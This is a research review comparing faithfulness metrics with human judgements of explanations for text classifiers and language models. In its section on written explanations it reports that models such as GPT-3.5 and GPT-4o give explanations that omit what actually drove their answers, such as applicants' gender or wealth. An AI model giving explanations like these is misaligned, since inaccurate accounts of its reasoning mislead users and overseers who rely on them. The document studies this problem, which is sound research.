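On the newsgroup posts, both measures rank the five methods in the same order. On the reviews, both rank random words worst and LIME with 500 copies second worst, but the other three methods are too close to rank with confidence. Nguyen also replaced more and more of the ten highlighted words in film reviews with random ones. Readers' accuracy fell as the faithfulness score fell. For correctly classified positive reviews, accuracy dropped from 0.940 with no replacements to 0.736 with eight.

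Across individual explanations, the correlations were much weaker. On film reviews, the correlation between readers' accuracy and AOPC, the average loss of confidence as important words are removed, was 0.15 to 0.37. It was higher when the classifier was wrong, probably because readers could not succeed just by judging the review themselves. On newsgroup posts, it ranged from −0.16 to 0.34. For one group of correctly classified posts, readers tended to be less accurate on explanations that either faithfulness score rated as more faithful.

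Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared nine versions of six explanation methods on e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets. They measured how well each method's scores matched human rationales, and how much the models' performance fell as they masked the highest-scoring words. Gradient methods generally did best on both measures, as long as the researchers combined each word's gradients by their overall size. When they averaged the gradients, positive and negative values could cancel out, and the match with human rationales was close to random.

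In the comparison between models, however, explanations of BERT matched human rationales best, while explanations of a CNN, a much simpler network, had the highest faithfulness scores for seven of the nine versions. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that agreement with human rationales and faithfulness are separate properties. But the gap could also come from differences in how the models handle masked words.

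Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, argue that a single method can give explanations that are both faithful and plausible. They used GPT-4 to rank words by importance in film reviews, requests to a voice assistant and newsgroup posts, and compared its rankings with those of six explanation methods for BERT and RoBERTa. Shapley values and LIME had the best faithfulness scores overall. On the reviews and requests, more than 60% of their top four words were also in GPT-4's top four.

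Chance could account for much of that overlap, because the texts averaged only seven to nine words and two random choices of four words would share about two. Correlations between the full rankings were weak. GPT-4 also stood in for people, although its rankings correlated at 0.71 to 0.86 with those of one NLP researcher on samples of 74 to 86 texts.

Lu and Ma found that the words GPT-4 chose were fairly faithful. On newsgroup posts, they had a comprehensiveness of 0.58 for BERT, compared with 0.22 for words chosen by integrated gradients. GPT-4 had seen only the text and the label, so words that seem sensible to an outsider can still matter to a model.

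### Words that language models choose themselves

Fayyaz and colleagues compared the words that language models named when asked to explain an answer with the words picked out by gradients and attention. They measured how much each method's words overlapped with human rationales, then masked the same number of words for each method and counted how often the model's label changed. After they trained three models on each of three tasks, the method with the highest overlap also changed the most labels in six of nine cases, all on e-SNLI and FEVER. On the third task, identifying medical occupations from short biographies, the method with the highest overlap did not change the most labels for any of the three models.

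Some of these leads were tiny. For Mistral on FEVER, the best method changed only two more labels than the next, out of 300 texts. The differences were clearer for Llama-3 on e-SNLI:

| Words masked | Overlap with human rationales (F1) | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 49.2 | 46.0% |
| Gradient only | 44.6 | 45.0% |
| Attention | 28.6 | 29.7% |
| Named by the model | 30.0 | 22.3% |
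| Random | 26.5 | 28.3% |

Masking the human rationales changed at least as many labels as masking those from the best automatic method in eight of the nine cases. This is compatible with Carton and colleagues' results, where the words people marked also had high comprehensiveness for the most accurate model.

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, reach a more favourable conclusion about the words models choose. They asked four language models to mark the words that supported their correct answers. Chance-corrected agreement with people was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on English film-review sentences. On news articles about forced labour, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, depending on the model and the type of abuse. In both datasets, masking the words the models chose reduced confidence in the correct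 answer at least as quickly as masking the words people chose, and usually faster than masking words chosen by gradient-based methods.

Brandl and Eberle's comparison with gradients favoured the words that people and models marked. Those words had no ranking, so Brandl and Eberle masked first whichever ones lowered the model's confidence most, which is the effect the test measures. They masked the gradient-based words in the order the gradients ranked them. When they masked the models' chosen words in random order, the early drop in confidence was much smaller. Fayyaz and colleagues gave no method this advantage and found the opposite ranking of the methods after training, but they also used different tasks and included the models' mistakes.

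The studies differ in what they count as a human judgement, and most use words that annotators had already marked instead of readers' responses to the highlights:

| Study | Human measure | Faithfulness score | Models | Unit compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues | Human rationales, scored directly | Sufficiency | Four types, including RoBERTa | Models | Lower for RoBERTa than for simpler models on five of six datasets |
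| Basu and Chakraborty | Overlap with human rationales | Win rate | GPT-2, DeepSeek-7B, Mistral-7B | Examples | *r* from −0.018 to 0.033 |
| Nguyen | Readers' predictions of the output | AOPC | Small neural network | Examples | Correlation from −0.16 to 0.37 |
| Nguyen | Readers' predictions of the output | Words deleted before the label changes | Small neural network | Methods | Same order on posts, similar order on reviews |
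| Atanasova and colleagues | Match with human rationales | Loss of performance under masking | CNN, LSTM, BERT | Methods | Gradients generally lead on both |
| Atanasova and colleagues | Match with human rationales | Loss of performance under masking | CNN, LSTM, BERT | Models | BERT leads on human match, the CNN usually on faithfulness |
| Lu and Ma | Overlap with GPT-4's choices | Sufficiency, comprehensiveness, change in log-odds | BERT, RoBERTa | Methods | Shapley values and LIME do well on both |
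| Fayyaz and colleagues | Overlap with human rationales | Labels changed by masking | Mistral, Llama-2, Llama-3, after training | Methods | Same leader in six of nine cases |
| Brandl and Eberle | Agreement with human rationales | Loss of confidence under masking | Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3, Mistral | Sources of words | Models' own choices match people partly and score at least as well as human rationales |

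### How methods can agree when examples do not

The results for methods and for single examples can both be right. Suppose three methods highlight words in the same four texts. Each cell below gives a faithfulness score and then the overlap with the human rationale, both invented.

| Text | Method A | Method B | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.0 |
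| 3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.0, 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Average | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2 |

On average, A scores higher than B and B scores higher than random words on both measures, so the correlation between the three pairs of averages is 1. But within any one method, the correlation is 0. Of A's two most faithful highlights, one has high overlap and the other low, and the same is true of its two least faithful ones. The reasons some texts get high faithfulness scores are unrelated to the reasons some get high overlap. Averaging cancels these differences between texts and leaves only the differences between methods.

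When the methods are pooled, the correlation across all twelve highlights is 0.24, and it comes entirely from differences between methods. This matters when comparing Nguyen's correlations with Basu and Chakraborty's. Nguyen combined explanations from all five methods, including random words, so some of the positive correlation may show only that readers do badly with random highlights. Basu and Chakraborty calculated each correlation within one method, so differences between methods could not raise it.

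Nguyen's data also show why differences between texts can make the two measures disagree. Readers predicted the classifier's output more accurately when it was more confident. But on film reviews, greater confidence went with much lower AOPC scores (a correlation of −0.865 for gradient highlights). An easy review can therefore produce good human predictions and a poor faithfulness score. Comparing methods on the same reviews removes this problem. After Nguyen adjusted for confidence and for whether the classifier was right, highlights with higher AOPC scores still helped readers more, but AOPC, confidence and correctness together explained only 13% of the variation in readers' accuracy.

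Knowing that human judgements and faithfulness scores rank explanation methods in the same order helps people choose a method, but it doesn't help them judge whether a particular highlight is faithful. Such agreement can also be weak evidence, since two unrelated measures will rank three methods in the same order one time in six.

### Three explanations for a low correlation

If human judgements and faithfulness scores correlate weakly across individual examples, the model may reason differently from people, the human measure may be poor, or the faithfulness score may be poor. More than one of these can be true, and each requires different evidence.

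Human judgements and faithfulness scores may disagree when a model depends on words that people would never choose. Nguyen's classifier learned from its training data to treat "quentin" and "clint" as signs of a positive review. These names were among the highlighted words in a review it wrongly called positive, and most readers guessed its output incorrectly. In a newsgroup post, the highlighted words included "thank", "mail" and "seminary", which were more common in posts about Christianity. Deleting a small share of the words changed the classifier's label, so the highlight had a good faithfulness score. But readers could see that the post came from an atheism group and guessed "atheism".

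Researchers could test this explanation by planting a cue like "Danish" in the training data, so that they know which highlight is correct. If the faithfulness score is higher for the planted word while human measures are higher for "wonderful", both are working as intended. With an ordinary model, researchers could change the words people marked and see whether the label changes as a person would expect. If overlap and faithfulness correlate only in the texts where the label changes that way, differences between the model and people explain much of the low overall correlation.

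The human measure may instead be too noisy or may capture the wrong thing. Brandl and Eberle had three people mark evidence for and against claims about climate change, and their chance-corrected agreement with one another averaged only 0.36. The best model's agreement with their combined choices, 0.24, looks less poor by comparison. Carton and colleagues' rationales for SST were derived by a rule from ratings of how positive or negative each phrase was, rather than from people marking reasons.

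Overlap also treats each word separately. Sun notes that single highlighted words can't show interactions, such as the link between a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence. In the example of the man on the couch, highlighting "sits" but not "laying" would get half the available matches, although neither word shows a contradiction on its own.

Researchers could check the human measure by having several people mark the same texts and others predict the model's output from the highlights. If faithfulness scores correlate with the accuracy of these predictions but not with overlap, then the problem is the overlap measure. Nguyen's correlations were higher than Basu and Chakraborty's, which fits this account, but the studies also used different models, tasks and scores.

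The faithfulness score may be unreliable too. It depends on the removal method, and Carton and colleagues found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness could keep fluctuating between passes through the training data after RoBERTa's accuracy had settled. As Fayyaz and colleagues trained Mistral on the medical biographies, the overlap between its gradient highlights and human rationales rose from 40.8 to 46.9, but the share of labels that changed when those highlights were masked fell from 30.3% to 15.9%. They suggest that the model had learned to use more of the other words, so the fall may not mean the highlights became less accurate.

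Faithfulness scores can work well when the right answer is known. For logistic regression, Nguyen could calculate exactly how much each word contributed to a prediction, and ranking words by these contributions gave a better AOPC than any other method. This is an easy case because the model adds up each word's contribution separately, so deleting some words doesn't change what the others contribute.

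For more complex models, researchers could score every highlight twice, with different random words and different removal methods. If the two sets of scores barely correlate with each other, they have little chance of correlating with a human measure. Statisticians describe the effect of such noise with the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

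where a reliability of 1 means that repeating the measurement gives the same ranking of examples. If the true correlation were 0.30 and the reliabilities were 0.5 and 0.4, the observed correlation would be about 0.13. That is just below what Basu and Chakraborty had a good chance of detecting. They do not report either reliability, so their result can't show whether the underlying relationship is absent or only hidden by noise.

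An easy next step would be to repeat their calculation with a model that performs well on e-SNLI, using only the examples it labels correctly. The human rationale and the win rate would then concern the same label. If the correlation rose, the models' mistakes had obscured a relationship. If it stayed near zero, researchers would have a better reason to take repeated measurements and recruit live readers.

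## Explanations that language models write in sentences

A highlighted word such as "did" can be a faithful explanation and still mean nothing to a reader. Language models can instead explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which people usually find easy to follow. The main worry with these explanations is faithfulness, because a fluent explanation may leave out what the answer depended on.

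In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and gave a short list of good qualities for each. Over 100 runs, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, character and age but never gender, so an employer who read only one of them would have no sign that gender had affected the choice.

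### Before or after the answer

A model can answer first and then explain, producing the answer y from the input x and then the written text e from x and y. It can also reason in writing before it answers, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. In that case, it produces e from x and then y from x and e.

An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer, so it is faithful only if it correctly describes what did. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, but the model might have given the same answer without that reasoning. In the film review example, a model could write "the reviewer calls the cast wonderful" before or after its answer, even if "Danish" determined the label.

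In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that models can report on their own decisions. A model writes an explanation by the same process as any other text, and they argue that this process has no access to information about how the model made its prediction. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. The argument about access gives reason for suspicion but doesn't prove the point, since a model that rereads the same input could still pick out the features that affected its answer.

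### How researchers score faithfulness

Researchers test written explanations indirectly, because an explanation that was never part of the input can't be deleted from it. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) compares seven such tests. Counterfactual edits and simulatability apply to explanations written after the answer, four others apply to reasoning written before the answer, and CC-SHAP applies to both.

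| Test | What the program does | Sign of unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | Inserts a random adjective or adverb into the input | The answer changes, but the explanation doesn't mention the new word |
| Simulatability | Has another model predict the answer with and without the explanation | The explanation doesn't improve the prediction |
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short | The answer stays the same |
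| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with ellipses | The answer stays the same |
| Adding mistakes | Puts an error into the reasoning | The answer stays the same |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning | The answer changes |
| CC-SHAP | Computes Shapley scores for the input words, once for the answer and once for the explanation | The two sets of scores differ |

Each test has loopholes. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, point out that a model can pass the counterfactual test by repeating the whole input in its explanation. The test also counts an explanation as faithful by default if the inserted word doesn't change the answer, which happened in 10% to 70% of cases with models trained to follow instructions. Tests that damage the reasoning have a similar problem with easy questions, because a model may keep a correct answer whether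 or not its reasoning was faithful. CC-SHAP checks whether the same input words led to both the answer and the explanation, but it doesn't check what the explanation claims about those words.

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) compares explanations with an outside reference, the words that predict the label in a simple linear classifier. When DeepSeek-R1's label was correct, its explanations mentioned more words that supported the label and fewer that contradicted it. But removing the supporting words from news articles lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 points more than removing random words, so the supporting words had little effect on the model's labels. Patil does not present the comparison as a direct measure of faithfulness.

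### Changing one concept at a time

Matton and colleagues compare what influences a model's answers with what its explanations cite. They work with concepts, such as the applicants' ages, because written explanations usually refer to concepts rather than single words. Their method has five steps:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and other values each could have.
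2. GPT-4o rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else kept the same.
3. The model under test answers the original and each rewritten question 50 times, with an explanation each time.
4. The researchers calculate how much each concept changes the answers. GPT-4o judges how often the explanations present that concept as an influence.
5. The researchers correlate the two sets of numbers.

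The causal effect of a concept C in question x is

CE(x, C) = average over new values c′ of D( P(answer | x with c′) ‖ P(answer | x) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For the nursing question, swapping the genders changes the probabilities of choosing the two applicants from 0.26 and 0.74 to 0.70 and 0.30. The effect is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42. Gender therefore has a large effect and a mention rate of zero.

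In another question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model has to pick which man is "generally incompetent" or answer that this is undetermined.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect, mentions | GPT-4o: effect, mentions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect, mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, 1.00 | 0.03, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.55 |
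| What they had signed up for | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.00 |
| How wealthy they were | 0.28, 0.02 | 0.64, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.10 |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help, although the actions were just as ambiguous. They suggest that safety training had taught it to avoid choosing when a question mentions social groups. GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help when he was rich, an influence its explanations also left out.

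The correlation between GPT-4o's three pairs of numbers is −0.50. Three points make an unreliable correlation, so the researchers fit all the questions together with a statistical model that pulls each score towards the average, which gives the reported score of −0.34. Claude's score of 0.45 is hard to interpret because none of the edits changed its answers much, and the three effects are identical to two decimal places. A correlation depends on relative differences, so it is a poor measure when nothing tested in the question mattered.

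Across 30 questions about social groups, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the ranking is not reliable. All three models date from 2024 or earlier. The specific omissions are more informative than the scores. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the social questions, but its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, and hiding social bias may be worse than hiding a safety measure. In a medical question about a cheerleader who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. They nearly always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

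Rewritten questions are still ordinary text, so this method largely avoids the strange inputs that masking creates. But it depends on GPT-4o editing the questions correctly, and Matton and colleagues found some errors in the edits. It can also fail when concepts are correlated, because the model being tested may infer the removed concept from the rest of the question.

### Testing the tests

Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's answer, so Zaman and Srivastava created cases in which they had grounds to know which explanation was faithful. For a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edited the model to make one version that treats her as a researcher and another that treats her as a lawyer. Both versions answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is therefore faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

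They then calculated how often each metric gave the faithful explanation the higher score:

diagnosticity = pairs in which score(faithful) > score(unfaithful) / all pairs

Random scores without ties would give 0.50. In the main experiments, the researchers edited the models by putting the new facts in the prompt, and a program generated the explanations to match. These are the results for two of the four tasks, with Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion):

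| Metric | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Counting objects, Qwen | Counting objects, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.551 | 0.466 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning first | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
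| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |

No metric beat 0.50 for every task and model. Paraphrasing came closest, with a significant advantage in five of eight comparisons. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, no metric was significantly better than chance.

The scores near zero are less bad than they look, because the formula counts a tie as a failure, and a metric whose only possible outputs are "faithful" and "unfaithful" often gives both explanations the same label. A metric that chose between those labels at random, with equal odds, would score the faithful explanation higher only a quarter of the time. The counterfactual test probably scored exactly zero because neither ready-made explanation could mention a randomly inserted word. When Zaman and Srivastava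 changed the filler-token test from a yes-or-no result to a graded score, its result for Qwen on fact-checking rose from 0.008 to 0.824. They conclude that graded metrics are more diagnostic, but some of that rise comes from having fewer ties.

Ties don't explain the failures of the graded metrics. The filler-token test usually favoured the faithful explanation for Qwen and the unfaithful one for Gemma, so a researcher testing a new model wouldn't know whether the explanation it favours is the faithful one. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that cutting reasoning short can produce out-of-distribution inputs, as masking does.

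Their labels can also be wrong. To check the edits, they tested whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable for each edited model than the other explanation. It nearly always was on fact-checking, but on analogies about capital cities it was less than half the time. CC-SHAP's highest result, 0.939 for Gemma, comes from those analogies, so it is weak evidence that the metric works.

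Sun's team approached the same problem by having models write several chains of reasoning, scoring the chains with one faithfulness metric, and training the models to prefer the highest-scoring chains over the lowest. If all the metrics measured the same thing, better scores on one should bring better scores on the others. Across three models and six metrics, gains on one test that alters the input or the reasoning usually didn't carry over to other tests of that kind. Gains were more consistent when the training used a metric that checks whether a model's answer changes after it unlearns the content of a reasoning step. But Sun also cites evidence that unlearning irrelevant content can change answers, so that metric may be distorted too.

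### Do more plausible explanations score as more faithful?

Yeo and colleagues use activation patching to measure how faithful a language model's explanation is. They run the model on a question and save its internal states. Then they replace a few words so that the correct answer changes, and run the model again. During the second run, they copy in one saved state, for one word at one layer, and measure how far this restores the original output. Repeating this for every word and layer produces a map of the states that matter for the answer. They make a second map for the explanation. The faithfulness score is the cosine similarity between the two maps, which compares their patterns regardless of overall magnitude.

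They compared these scores with plausibility for six versions of Gemma 2 on two datasets. GPT-4o judged plausibility by answering six questions about each explanation. Models with more plausible explanations tended to have higher faithfulness scores on both datasets.

Yeo and colleagues urge caution because their sample has only six models. At that size, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were also generally better at the tasks, so general ability could have raised both scores. As with word highlights, the two scores may agree on average but not for individual explanations. GPT-4o also had to rate whether each explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making, which it could not check.

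Sun concludes that the two qualities "need not improve together". Training on some faithfulness metrics made the models' reasoning agree visibly better with their answers, while training on others improved the scores but changed the text little. Sun bases this conclusion on a manual reading of examples rather than a measured correlation.

Human raters provide some evidence, most of it from small studies. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), which is also a chapter of Sun's thesis, had models explain why they were unsure about a claim. It compared a plain prompt with two methods that pointed the model to agreeing or conflicting phrases in the evidence, one of which also steered the model's attention towards those phrases. It measured faithfulness as the correlation between how much a word changed the model's uncertainty and whether the explanation mentioned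 that word. For Qwen on one dataset, the correlation was −0.080 with the plain prompt, 0.089 with the phrases and 0.102 with both phrases and steering.

Twelve people ranked 120 of these explanations. They ranked both guided methods above the plain prompt, but ranked the most faithful method slightly below the other guided one for overall quality. The raters often disagreed, so this small difference is weak evidence that faithfulness conflicts with plausibility. A guided explanation came first for overall quality 67.8% of the time, but this doesn't show much of a preference for guided explanations, because two of the three explanations in each ranking were guided and chance would give about 67%.

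Plausibility ratings can be so close to the maximum that they have almost no room to show an improvement. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes training that makes models rely on the same parts of the input for their answers and explanations. Three annotators rated the plausibility of the original models' explanations at an average of 2.92 out of 3, and that of the trained models' explanations at 2.88, so the training did little harm to plausibility.

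Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, collected 9,600 ratings from eight people who judged explanations of hate speech labels. Their faithfulness ratings barely correlated with what Aziz calls ground-truth faithfulness (*r* below 0.03), but that ground truth came from human rationales, not from the model. The more informative result is that trust ratings were 96% to 98% as high when the label was wrong as when it was right.

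Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people understand how a model uses its written reasoning. Participants had to identify which step had influenced a later one, and the researchers determined the correct answer by counterfactual measurement. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when participants largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time. Readers can evidently follow a chain of reasoning as an argument and still misjudge which parts the model used.

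### Turning highlights into sentences

A program can also put highlighted words into a sentence, which might combine the grounding of a highlight with the readability of prose. Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth tested this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage. GPT-5-mini, rather than a person, saw how a model had answered the first question and predicted the model's answer to the second, with or without an explanation of the first answer.

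Some explanations used a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the evidence that an attribution method ranked highest. For others, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the selected evidence as a fluent sentence. The table shows how many percentage points each type added to the judge's exact-match accuracy.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
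| Template with words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Template with a sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template with a sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Evidence rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Quoting a whole sentence from the passage helped the judge, but rewriting isolated words as a grammatical sentence raised its exact-match score by only about two points. Exact match may penalise rewriting that changes the wording of a possible answer, but the more lenient F1 score also rose by only two or three points.

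The models' own reasoning helped most, but mainly because it contained information about the passage. When the judge used Llama's reasoning to predict the other models' answers, accuracy still rose by an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters of the gain for Llama itself. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the judge correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the office was founded. Any careful reader of the passage could have noticed this, so a large gain in this test doesn't show that the reasoning faithfully describes one particular model.

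Ratings from a second judge, DeepSeek-R1, showed a similar pattern for Llama, but this judge is also a language model. Hong and Roth say it is still unclear how closely such judges match human understanding. People may need more help finding the relevant sentence in a passage, or may trust a fluent version more than the judge did.

In an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), human participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version, which might, for example, replace "all" with "some". There were 50 questions with seven altered versions each. Participants predicted more accurately when they could read GPT-4's explanation, but the explanations came in the second phase of the study, so practice may account for part of the gain.

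Explanations also helped language-model judges in that study. A weaker judge improved by about 30 percentage points, and a stronger one, which already predicted better than the weaker one without explanations, improved by about 15. Explanations written after the answer helped these judges slightly more than reasoning written before it, the opposite of the SQuAD result. The best form of explanation therefore seems to depend on the questions and on who is predicting.

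### Explanations that people can act on

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests based on altering or removing parts of the input are poorly suited to language models. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a missing comma can change its answer, so a change after an edit may have nothing to do with the explanation. A model can also ignore the edited text and answer from what it learned in training. It may refuse to answer if the text is unnatural, and text written by another model may contain patterns that the tested model can exploit.

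These objections don't rule out every such test. Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers per question, which averages out much of the random variation. Comparing an edit's effect with that of harmless rewordings would show how much of it comes from sensitivity to phrasing. Herrewijnen and colleagues also accept that if an explanation attributes an answer to certain words, and removing them doesn't change the answer, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

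One proposal is that researchers also judge explanations by actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. A faithful explanation may be too technical to act on, but a model could translate it into plain language for someone without expertise. A model could also give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor, or several models could argue for different views.

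Their proposal keeps faithfulness alongside actionability, and they state that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". This is clearly true when the action concerns the model, such as deciding whether to trust it to compare job applicants of different genders. It is less clear for the doctor, who can check an argument about a diagnosis against the patient's records even if the model reached its own conclusion another way. In that case the argument needs to be sound, and the doctor needs access to the evidence to judge whether it is.

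A user study in Sun's thesis suggests that people look at the evidence when it is easy to reach. Participants decided whether to accept a model's verdicts on claims, and could open two passages of evidence for each claim. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. Most participants (64%) opened both passages for every claim, and participants generally regarded the evidence as their most reliable source. The explanations did not make them rely too much on the model, and some participants used the passages to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading.
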